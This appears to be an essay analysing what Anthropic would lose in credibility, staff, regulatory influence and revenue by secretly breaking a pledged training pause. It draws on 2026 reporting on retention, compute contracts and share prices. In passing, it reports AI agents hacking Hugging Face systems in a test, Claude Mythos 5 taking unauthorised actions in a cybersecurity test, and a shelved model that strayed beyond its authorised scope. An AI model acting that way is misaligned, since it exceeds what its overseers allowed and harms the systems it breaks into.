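Hot Air objects that Anthropic's sample legislation sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^25 computing operations in training. Hot Air estimates that today's frontier models use around 10^27, a hundred times as much, so the definition could cover many smaller developers. But Anthropic based the draft on its June framework, which also had a financial test. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework would cover a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeded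 $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeded $1 billion. If a final bill kept that test, it would exempt most newcomers, which would make it a poor way to protect incumbents.

Hot Air's complaint about evaluators is harder to dismiss. It claims that the people qualified to inspect AI companies mostly have financial or personal ties to Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety, which wants far stricter regulation than Hot Air does, writes in *AISN #86* that Anthropic's leaders built most of the AI safety field and are "roughly its sole funder", and that this discourages criticism. The funding claim is probably exaggerated, since the field has other large donors, but a government that licensed evaluators would have to check who paid them.

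Other critics think Anthropic worries about the wrong harms. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says Anthropic has always focused on future catastrophes at the expense of harm that AI can do now. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she describes the February policy change as Anthropic dropping a "veneer of safety". For these critics, a broken promise about catastrophic risk would mostly confirm what they already thought of the company.

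### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's stock market debut, CAIS organised a three-sentence public statement against the company, *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI that the company itself warns could escape human control. It says Anthropic uses "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

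The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reported at least 80 signatories by the first day, and CAIS later counted more than 1,000. They include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the legal scholar Laurence Tribe. The founder of PauseAI, which campaigns to stop frontier development, also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who is best known for wanting faster AI development. Some signatories have a stake in the matter because they work at other AI companies.

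Parts of the statement are stronger than others. Its claim that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly" fits the lapsed promise to define ASL-4, but not the February change, which Anthropic announced. The leaked draft gives some support to the charge about lobbying. On racing, Mint notes that Anthropic's prospectus describes a "virtuous cycle", in which each Claude helps to build the next, as a possible competitive advantage.

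Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that more than 100 people gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters the next day to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety, spoke to them.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment, and it does not appear to have answered the statement directly since. In his November essay, the closest thing to a response, Amodei admits to many mistakes but argues that Anthropic's record vindicates its strategy. When Coxon resigned, a spokesperson had claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". The company also defended itself by pointing to its RSP as setting out when to slow development, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, although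 it had withdrawn the policy's central promise seven months earlier.

### Whom a breach would persuade

Anthropic has already lost some credibility without secretly breaking a pause. Even before 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic and its main rival, OpenAI, the same safety grade, a C+, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A safety report card ranks AI company efforts to protect humanity* (2025).

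A breach would do the most damage among people who still trust Anthropic. For example, a senator who has come to think the company is 80% likely to be sincere might believe that a sincere company would secretly break its own delay 5% of the time, and a cynical one 40% of the time. If she learned of a breach, her estimate should fall to 33%. A colleague with the same assumptions who started at 10% would fall to about 1%, and would probably vote as he had already intended.

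Many lawmakers hold views on AI that don't depend on what Anthropic says. Representative Greg Casar responded to Amodei's essay by writing, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." He and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI outright, and they don't need Anthropic's testimony to argue for that. President Trump has called talk of AI endangering humanity a hoax. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

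Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and their leaders have promised AI legislation. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor, told Stanton that voters had shown in the midterms that they were unhappy about AI. Their discontent probably gives Democrats a stronger reason to act than anything Anthropic says. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs, expects Trump to veto whatever they pass, so Anthropic might not get a federal law soon even if it were fully trusted.

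Anthropic has more influence over what a bill contains. Cimino said that it drafted its text because federal policymakers wanted to know what its ideas would look like as legislation. Those policymakers have to rely on AI companies for some facts, such as how long a developer can wait before using a new model for research. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's experience will show lawmakers how pacing could work. If Anthropic secretly ignored its 14-day wait, that experience would be worthless as evidence, and opponents of a 60-day rule could argue that even the company backing it could not tolerate a two-week wait.

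Rivals would benefit too, because a company that had promised to match Anthropic's precautions could drop them and blame Anthropic. The Race to the Top would then lead to weaker precautions.

Breaking the commitment would be a good argument for regulation. Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation" as a complete solution, because a single company's defection could endanger the public. If Anthropic defected, Congress would have more reason to pass a strict law and less reason to let Anthropic help write it.

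## Recruiting and keeping staff

A researcher who stops trusting Anthropic can leave more easily than a customer can, because she has no software to rebuild and rivals are already trying to hire her. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports on an analysis by Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Only a fairly small group has the experience to train and improve a frontier model, and companies move fast when one of them becomes available. In July 2026 Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines, a start-up she had co-founded. Two days later, it was reported that she was joining OpenAI to lead research on recursive self-improvement, according to *Anthropic CEO急了* (新智元, 2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet.

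These researchers can be selective about where they work. Exame's *Entrar na Anthropic virou passaporte para o clube dos milionários* (2026) reports that, besides pay, they want computing power, influence over what their company builds and freedom to follow their own technical approach, and that ideological differences can matter as much as salary. If a reputation for caution helps Anthropic hire them, losing it could slow the company's research even if every customer stayed.

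### What Anthropic claims about its recruits

In his November essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because it was known for "some responsible or positive practice X". He asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He claims that those companies almost always then become "much more interested in X", which is how the Race to the Top is supposed to work.

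It is also the company's own account, and Amodei gives no figures. He doesn't specify X, so we can't tell how often a promise to pause was the deciding practice. The best evidence on that is still the remark by Drake Thomas, the Anthropic employee, that the old policy played some role in recruitment but mattered less than talk of not pushing the frontier.

Anthropic's founders also tell investors that their devotion to the mission is a competitive advantage that helps attract talent, according to the Greek business site Newmoney. In the risk factors of its S-1, Anthropic warns that competitive pressure, the departure of senior staff or rapid growth could pull it away from the mission and undermine the culture it credits for its success. Secretly starting a training run early to keep up with a rival would be an example of competitive pressure pulling it away from the mission.

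Candidates have a reason to exaggerate their interest in the mission. Nick Lewis, an Anthropic recruiter, says in SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025) that every candidate has a culture interview and that Anthropic will turn away even top talent who don't share its values. Anyone who wants the job will presumably talk about safety. By August 2026 Amodei was worried that new people were coming for the pay instead of the mission, according to Exame, citing a report by Axios. His worry is more believable than most of what the company has said about its recruits, because it doesn't flatter Anthropic.

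### Measurements of hiring and retention

The most quoted figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracked staff at the main AI companies through public LinkedIn profiles. It found that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there at the end of their second year. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and the ratio for Google DeepMind was nearly 11 to 1. Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war* gives a later SignalFire count of how many engineers each company hired for every one it lost, and Zeki has calculated a similar ratio.

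| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff still there after two years (published May 2025) | 80% | 67% | 78% | SignalFire |
| Engineers hired for each one lost (published August 2025) | 2.68 | 2.18 | 1.17 (all of Google) | Mint |
| Researchers and advanced engineers hired for each one lost (2025) | 22 | 5.7 | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | Nolan |
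| Share of DeepMind's leavers who went there (year to August 2026) | 25% | 14% | – | Nolan |

The 80% retention figure has little to do with the promise to pause. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that it covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023. Anthropic first published the RSP in September 2023, so none of them can have joined because of it, although it may have helped to keep them. Heather Doshay, a partner at SignalFire, told Mint that Anthropic is uniquely outspoken about safety, yet DeepMind kept almost as large a share of its staff. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) warns that AI start-ups are too small and too young for anyone to assess their retention easily.

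The ratios of hires to departures mostly reflect growth. A company of 1,000 people that loses 100 and hires 2,000 has a ratio of 20 to 1. If it loses 100 and hires 200, the ratio is 2 to 1, although its staff are no more likely to leave.

Zeki's growth rates allow a rough correction. Since 2022, Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year and OpenAI's by 97%. If 2025 was an average year, Anthropic lost about 7 people for every 100 it had in January (152 ÷ 21), and OpenAI lost about 21 (97 ÷ 4.7). So Anthropic still seems to have retained staff better than OpenAI. But SignalFire's ratio for Anthropic is 2.68 and Zeki's is 22, for overlapping periods. Zeki counts a narrower group, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap, so I trust the ranking more than the numbers.

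### Pay, shares and popular products

Money could explain much of this loyalty. According to Exame, an employee who received $100,000 of Anthropic shares in 2023 had about $23 million on paper by August 2026, without accounting for dilution or limits on selling. Even the stakes of people who joined in late 2025 had grown fivefold.

Meta tested that loyalty in the summer of 2025, when it made enormous offers to researchers at rival companies. Amodei refused to match them, saying that some of his staff "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg" and that Meta was trying to buy "alignment with the mission". Mint named only two engineers who had left for Meta. This is decent evidence that some people at Anthropic would turn down money, but investors valued the company at $170 billion then and value it at around $1 trillion now, so staying may have looked like the better investment.

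Michael Shamos, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Mint that the competition for staff probably runs in cycles, with candidates favouring whichever company has the hottest model. He thought mission and culture mattered more when the salaries on offer were not wildly different. SignalFire suggested other attractions, including flexible work, autonomy for researchers and Claude's popularity with programmers.

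None of these datasets records why people moved. To isolate the effect of Anthropic's safety reputation, researchers would have to survey candidates who held offers from several companies, and no such survey seems to be public.

### Hiring after Anthropic dropped the pledge

Anthropic kept growing quickly after February 2026. It had about 5,300 employees on 30 September, according to thezvi, and NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* says its staff had tripled in a year. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that the technical share fell from 61% to 56%, because departments such as sales and finance grew faster. The number of technical employees still rose over the year, from perhaps 1,100 to roughly 3,000.

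Some of Anthropic's new recruits could have worked almost anywhere. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, joined in May. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work at DeepMind, followed in June, and two of his colleagues came soon after. In August the head of the recruitment firm Christian & Timbers ranked Anthropic as the hardest American technology company to poach from, according to the Thai news site RYT9. This is only one recruiter's opinion, but he has no obvious reason to favor Anthropic.

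A modest loss of appeal might still not show up in these figures. In July 2025, 88% of people offered technical jobs at Anthropic accepted. If dropping the pledge had cut that to 80%, Anthropic could have hired just as many people by making 10% more offers, and nobody outside would have noticed. No later acceptance rate seems to be public, and nobody can calculate two-year retention before 2028 for people hired since the change.

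A fall in hiring would also be ambiguous, because Anthropic needs fewer people for some work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which the company published, found that AI agents under employees' direct control were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. About a third of machine-learning managers said in April that they were hiring less because of AI. Junior staff fell from 27% of technical hires to 9%, so Anthropic increasingly depends on experienced people, who have the most alternatives.

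### Coxon's resignation and the rift with safety researchers

The clearest signs of damage come from people who care deeply about catastrophic risk. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned in February, before the new policy took effect. In a farewell post quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*, he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions".

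Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September attracted far more attention. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) reports that he was 27 and had spent three years on pre-training research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and left the industry. He had joined Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, so the reputation was still attracting people around the time the company dropped its pledge, but he stayed less than a year.

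Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, though he considered the risk from current models low. Hubinger stayed, so two people can evidently share much the same fears and make opposite decisions about working at Anthropic.

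Some safety researchers outside the company have turned hostile. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that many of the researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that it had sometimes struggled to preserve its safety culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision.

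This matters for recruitment because most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. But people who criticise a company to a journalist are not a representative sample of those who might apply to it, and Adler didn't say how many researchers he meant. Much of the anger is also about Anthropic racing towards self-improving AI at all, as in the statement the Center for AI Safety organised. Breaking a commitment to pause wouldn't change the decision of people who already refuse to work there for that reason.

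### Who would leave after a breach

Most of Anthropic's engineers would probably stay. If a breach became known and lowered two-year retention from 80% to OpenAI's 67%, about 690 more of Anthropic's 5,300 employees would leave over two years, or 345 a year. Anthropic added roughly 3,500 people in the year to September, so replacing those employees would take about a tenth of its hiring at that pace. OpenAI has remained at the frontier despite its lower retention.

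DeepMind's experience suggests that a laboratory can suffer a larger loss when it stops being what its recruits signed up for. In 2023 DeepMind was hiring about 12 researchers and engineers for each one it lost, and by the third quarter of 2026 only about two. Over those years Google reorganised the laboratory around its Gemini products and made it harder to publish research. One former engineer told Nolan that people who thought they had joined a research laboratory "were asked to build products for Google". Rivals were also offering a lot of money, so we can't attribute the whole decline to disappointment. The changes at DeepMind also affected people's daily work, whereas most of Anthropic's engineers would do the same work after a breach became public.

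Safety researchers would have much more reason to leave, because a quiet breach would mean the company had ignored the conditions their work was supposed to satisfy. Those who joined recently could also point to a fresh promise. On the day of Anthropic's stock market debut, Amodei said the company would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026).

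If 50 of them resigned, Anthropic would lose less than 1% of its staff, but it would have trouble replacing them. It could move other engineers into alignment work, as it is already doing, but they would bring technical skill without years of experience in alignment. New recruits with that experience would have to come from the community that Anthropic had just offended. Rivals have broken safety promises too, so employees might have few attractive places to go, which would persuade some to stay. But an employee whose shares have made her rich can afford to resign without another job once she is free to sell them.

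A few resignations by respected people can also influence a company out of proportion to their number. The Los Angeles Times describes Amodei's September essay, which called for the whole industry to slow down, as his response to Coxon. If that's right, one researcher's departure drew a bigger response from Anthropic than the public complaints about the February policy change did. Coxon worked on pre-training, so the people who would object to a breach are not all in safety teams. Some might be the people Anthropic asked to start the run.

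### What a long halt would do to recruitment

Anthropic could also lose staff by keeping the commitment. People who joined to build frontier models want to use a lot of computing power on ambitious experiments, and a halt in training would take much of that away. Exame reports that some researchers also expect AI to automate part of their work soon and want to secure their finances while their skills are still scarce. A year of waiting would be particularly expensive for them.

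A six-week delay is probably too short to drive out many of Anthropic's model builders, and the company has also given some of them safety work. Nolan reports that those it had already moved came mainly from its reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference teams and will stay in their new jobs indefinitely. Nolan also reports that the next group includes several senior leaders. No resignations over the delay seem to have become public, though it is early to expect them.

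The effect of a pause on staff would depend on whether Anthropic stopped releasing models or stopped training them. Karpathy joined in May, when by one account Anthropic was still holding back Mythos, so a halt on releases evidently doesn't deter every leading researcher. Staff can keep studying and improving a model that the public can't use. A long halt on training would be harder for them to tolerate, especially if OpenAI and Google carried on, and they might leave in groups, as happened when Jumper's colleagues followed him out of DeepMind.

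Anthropic could plausibly lose more engineers from a year-long halt on training than from an exposed breach, though the breach would drive away more safety researchers. The departing engineers would also help competitors more than the researchers would. Coxon left the industry, but a pre-training specialist who quit because she wanted to train models would most likely join a rival.

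## What an actual halt would cost

If Anthropic halted, it would lose time as well as engineers, and the delay could shrink or erase its lead over rivals and then reduce its revenue. How fast this happens depends on what Anthropic stops. If it delays a training run, customers notice nothing until the resulting model arrives late. If it withholds a finished model, it gives up sales of a model it has already paid to train. If it withdraws a model already on sale, it loses revenue the same day.

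Anthropic did all three in 2026. Amodei writes that the company has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He gives no amounts, so any estimate has to rely on indirect evidence.

### Delaying a training run

Most of Anthropic's work continues during the November delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that, according to the notes to Amodei's essay, smaller-scale research will make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time. The next model will probably arrive a little less than six weeks late, unless Anthropic extends the delay.

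Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days in a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The 14-day wait would matter more. Lifland expects it to delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over that research.

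Lifland estimates when AI will become dangerous, and the research that determines this mostly hasn't stopped. But customers care about when the next Claude goes on sale. A five-week launch delay can lose orders to a rival even if it has almost no effect on what AI can do in 2028.

Anthropic might also have lost nothing from the delay. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training some models and needed the computing power to refine them anyway. There is no evidence for this, but outsiders can't rule it out. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety work, which may be the larger sacrifice. If about 150 people move, that takes around 5% of Anthropic's technical staff off other work. Their new assignments have no end date, whereas the training delay is supposed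 to end in January.

Anthropic can meanwhile use the idle chips for other work, since it runs its computing power as a single pool, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. In the first half of 2026, training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion it spent on computing. Serving customers took only $2.38 billion and brought in $16.29 billion, or nearly $7 for each dollar spent. Anthropic told investors that customers consistently wanted more computing power than it had. If that is still true, a training delay could raise revenue for a few weeks, but Anthropic would lose revenue later because the new model would be late. The shortage may have eased, since growth has slowed and the company has bought extra capacity.

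Anthropic and OpenAI had both already paused some reinforcement learning in the summer. In this kind of training, a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused for two weeks after its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test. Anthropic paused for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government cybersecurity test.

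Neither company appears to have published an estimate of the cost. Anthropic disclosed its pause around the end of August and released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, so the pause can't have done much lasting damage to its products. Opus 5.5 might have come out earlier without the pause, but Mowshowitz thought it was clearly the best model available at its release.

### Withholding a finished model

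Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026, until it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use Mythos. Amodei wrote in an October post, which Constantin quotes, that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

If "several months" means four to six and "a significant chunk" means between a third and a half, Anthropic gave up between six weeks and three months of its lead. Amodei was defending the company against a critic, so he had a reason to make the sacrifice sound large. But the lead was probably real. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* reproduces test results that Anthropic published in April. In those results, Mythos solved 93.9% of the problems in a well-known set of software bugs, while Anthropic's best public model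 solved 80.8% and Google's solved 80.6%.

The lost revenue is much harder to find. Anthropic's revenue run rate more than tripled while it was holding Mythos back. A company that can't serve all its customers loses less by withholding a model, because it can sell the same computing power to people using its older ones. Anthropic gave up the higher price it could have charged for Mythos, and perhaps some customers who would have come only for that model.

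R&D World argues that a shortage of computing power probably also influenced the decision to restrict Mythos. In early April Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their plans with outside agent software, and its chatbot had been down for about 27 hours over the previous 90 days (98.73% uptime). If Anthropic could not have served Mythos to everyone before June anyway, the safety decision cost less than Amodei's remark suggests.

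A company's lead also shrinks whether or not the company uses it. In October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had such a model and four months after it began selling one widely. For this skill, the hold used up roughly half the time Mythos was clearly ahead of its Chinese competitors.

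Reuters, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. No published figure shows what this cost, and OpenAI has no share price from which to estimate it. Mowshowitz was already waiting for version 6.2 when he reviewed Anthropic's S-1 on thezvi. If OpenAI can replace a shelved model quickly, it loses a few months of sales from one version and keeps most of its market position.

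Anthropic's current hold on new releases overlaps with its training delay. The company released its latest models on 9 November and will not start pre-training the next one until January, so for part of the winter it may have little to withhold, though it could still be holding back improved versions of existing models. Adding the costs of the two measures together would count lost sales of the next model twice.

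Withholding a model from the public also does little to slow research, since Anthropic's own staff can keep using it. It therefore sets Anthropic back less than a training halt of the same length, but does less to reduce dangers that arise inside the company.

### Withdrawing models already on sale

In June 2026 Anthropic abruptly withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under new US export restrictions. Hindustan Times reports that the models were unavailable for several weeks and returned in early July, after Anthropic reworked their safeguards and, by its own account, agreed to work more closely with the government on testing before release. Anthropic didn't choose this halt, so it is poor evidence of what the company would give up voluntarily, but customers still lost access.

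Anthropic does not appear to have published how much it lost in sales. The loss was probably modest because Fable 5 had only just come out, so few businesses can have depended on it, and older Claude models stayed on sale. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue still more than doubled. The models came back early in the third quarter, so their absence can explain only a little of that quarter's slower growth.

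A broader withdrawal would be far more expensive. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's latest quarterly revenue, or over $1 billion a week. If Anthropic withdrew them all, some customers would go back to an older Claude model. Others could switch to a rival through the cloud marketplace where they already buy Claude. Customers who had built products on the newest models would be under the most pressure to switch.

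Anthropic could keep training during such a withdrawal, with more computing power than before because fewer customers would be using it. So a withdrawal, the halt that costs the most per week, might speed up the next model. It makes sense only if the danger comes from how the public uses the models on sale.

### The bills that continue during a halt

Anthropic has promised to pay its suppliers billions of dollars for computing power. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts these obligations with customers' freedom to leave at any time. The reported amounts vary widely.

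The lowest total comes from KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters story about a confidential draft of the prospectus. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) uses the public S-1, and UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* breaks down the same total. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains how MarketWatch reached a higher number, and UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* relays a Fortune report on the updated prospectus.

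| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| At least $518 billion | Reuters, September | Infrastructure with six partners over ten years |
| $542–567 billion | Fortune, October | $417 billion of agreements starting in 2026 and 2027, plus $125–150 billion of capacity reserved for 2028–2031 |
| About $800 billion | Tom's Hardware, October | Its own sum of the chip contracts in the S-1 |
| Up to $807 billion | MarketWatch, October | Firm commitments together with spending that may never happen |
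| $895.4 billion | Updated prospectus, via Fortune | Data centre commitments through 2045 |

Part of the gap between $518 billion and $895 billion comes from new deals. In May, Anthropic's contract with SpaceX was worth up to $45 billion, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. By October the two companies had expanded it to as much as $120.5 billion. Around the end of September, Anthropic also began signing leases worth $125.2 billion for data centres that partners will run for it. The SpaceX expansion and the leases together add about $200 billion, a little over half the gap, assuming the draft Reuters saw included none of it.

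The longer period probably explains much of the rest, since Reuters counted ten years and the updated prospectus runs to 2045. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) notes that some of the power deals last 20 years. The $321.4 billion in its title is for leases that had not started by 30 June and probably overlaps with the totals above, so adding it would count the same leases twice. Outsiders can't fully reconcile the totals because Anthropic redacted the overall figure in the October S-1.

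Reuters found that about 80% of the $518 billion either could not be cancelled or had to be paid regardless of use. That is $414 billion, an average of $41 billion a year. On 30 June Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to thezvi. This total of $131.7 billion would cover less than a third of the fixed amount, but Anthropic doesn't owe it all at once and also has revenue, which was running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter. By 30 September it had $146.6 billion available, including credit lines, and its stock market listing then raised about $81 billion.

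Anthropic could easily afford a short halt. Losing a fifth of its revenue for a whole year would cost it about $14 billion at the third-quarter rate.

The bills will grow, however. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest contracts will average $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything, about one and a half times current revenue. Anthropic expects SpaceX to finish delivering its capacity in December 2026, in the middle of the training delay, and will then owe SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month, or $4.3 billion over six weeks. The original contract let either side leave with 90 days' notice. It's unclear whether the expanded version does, but a 90-day notice period would be too long to help in a six-week delay anyway.

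Anthropic owes these bills whether it trains a model or not, so they aren't a cost of the halt itself. It loses only what it would have gained by using the chips for the halted work. But the bills limit how long it could operate on lower revenue, and some of its financing terms would make a long halt worse. Anthropic may pay part of what it owes to the chip company Broadcom with up to $42 billion in notes at 9% interest. If it misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13%, and the notes may convert into shares at a 15% discount. On the full amount, the extra interest would be about $1.7 billion a year.

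Anthropic might rent out chips it didn't need, but an analyst at the ratings agency KBRA warned that Google's specialised chips suit fewer users than Nvidia's. It might also renegotiate its payments. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that Amazon and Google, which are together due about $225 billion, are among Anthropic's largest shareholders. They would have good reason to accept late payment if the alternative was ruining a company they partly own.

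### What the share price did on 30 November

Investors in Anthropic's initial public offering, the largest on record, paid $83 a share. The price passed $115 on the first day of trading, fell to around $73 within days, and recovered to $91.88 by Friday 27 November.

Amodei published his essay the following Monday. Nolan reports the shares rose about 7% when the market opened. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* gives an opening price of $96.62, a rise of about 5%, so Nolan's figure may include the first few minutes of trading. The shares closed at $106.45, up 15.9%, according to the Associated Press story carried by WPXI.

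The market's rise that morning is weak evidence that investors liked the delay, because so much else was happening. Tech Trenches concedes that it can't tell how much of the rise was due to the essay. Even its more modest conclusion, that the market "did not read six weeks as a cost", goes a bit too far.

The index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close that day, which forced funds that track those indexes to buy the shares. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reports that the price had already risen about 11% on Friday and was up more than 3% before Monday's opening. Index buying would also help explain why the gain more than doubled between the morning and the close. But index buying doesn't guarantee a rise. SpaceX fell nearly 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq 100 in July, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures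 Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride*.

Several banks had also just begun covering the company with buy recommendations, as CFi.CN's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026) notes, and AI shares in general were recovering. CFi.CN does credit the essay with easing some investors' worries about how Anthropic develops its models.

Investors could already have known about the delay from the S-1, in which Anthropic also warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. If buyers at $83 took this into account, the price already reflected the cost of the delay. The new information on Monday would then have been the hold on releases, the possible extension and Amodei's proposals for regulation.

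Nolan also reports industry rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic hadn't confirmed this, and some experts thought the claims overblown. But the company soon published papers on flaws in some of the new encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers, though it said the flaws posed no immediate threat. CoinGape's *Anthropic to Join Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21* links a later one-day rise of nearly 9% to Anthropic's support for a faster move to quantum-resistant encryption. Investors who had heard the rumour may have been buying on 30 November because of it.

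The size of the rise is another reason not to attribute it to the delay. CoinGape's valuation implies about 13 billion shares, so Monday's gain added roughly $190 billion to Anthropic's value. Six weeks of its entire revenue is about $8 billion. If investors had thought the delay would cost $5 billion in profit, they should have marked the shares down by about 0.4%, which is too little to detect within a rise of 15.9%. The reaction shows little more than that investors didn't panic over a six-week delay.

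### Why six months would cost more than four times as much

Anthropic can halt for six weeks and still be roughly level with its competitors. A six-month halt is longer than its usual lead, so by the end it would probably be selling an inferior product.

As a rough calculation, suppose that Anthropic's next model would raise revenue by 20%. Anthropic earned about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter, so the increase would be $260 million a week. A six-week delay would cost about $1.6 billion, and a 26-week delay would cost $6.8 billion. If rivals also overtook Anthropic after 13 weeks and won a fifth of its existing business for the other 13, it would lose another $3.4 billion. The total would then be $10.2 billion, six and a half times the loss from the six-week delay, though the delay is only about four times as long.

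Both percentages are assumptions, and the total is revenue rather than profit. After serving customers and paying for partners and marketing, Anthropic kept about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of the year, so the lost profit would be closer to $7 billion. The calculation also assumes that customers return as soon as Anthropic catches up.

Customers might not leave so quickly. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals' for part of the third quarter, yet revenue grew by $5.4 billion in that quarter. This suggests that falling slightly behind slows growth without reversing it. But Anthropic recovered by releasing Opus 5.5, and after six months without training it would have no new model to release. By May 2027 every Claude model now on sale would be at least six months old, and Anthropic currently earns less than a fifth of its revenue from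 models that old.

A long halt could also set back Anthropic's research, because its researchers would be working with an older Claude while rivals' AI assistants improved. According to thezvi, the S-1 says that the core of Anthropic's business plan is using each model to build the next, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't complete this cycle. If that's right, the gap would keep widening during the halt, and the assumption that Anthropic would catch up as soon as its delayed model arrived is too optimistic.

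### How the price changes if rivals pause too

If every competitor stopped for the same six months, none of them could overtake Anthropic. Anthropic would avoid the $3.4 billion loss to rivals in the calculation above. It would also avoid some of the other $6.8 billion, because part of what a new model earns comes from winning customers from other companies and part from keeping up with their new models. Anthropic would mainly lose the sales that depend on AI doing things it can't do yet. Anthropic and its competitors would all still owe their suppliers.

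Fudan University summarises a report proposing that leading laboratories in several countries pause together, with effective verification.

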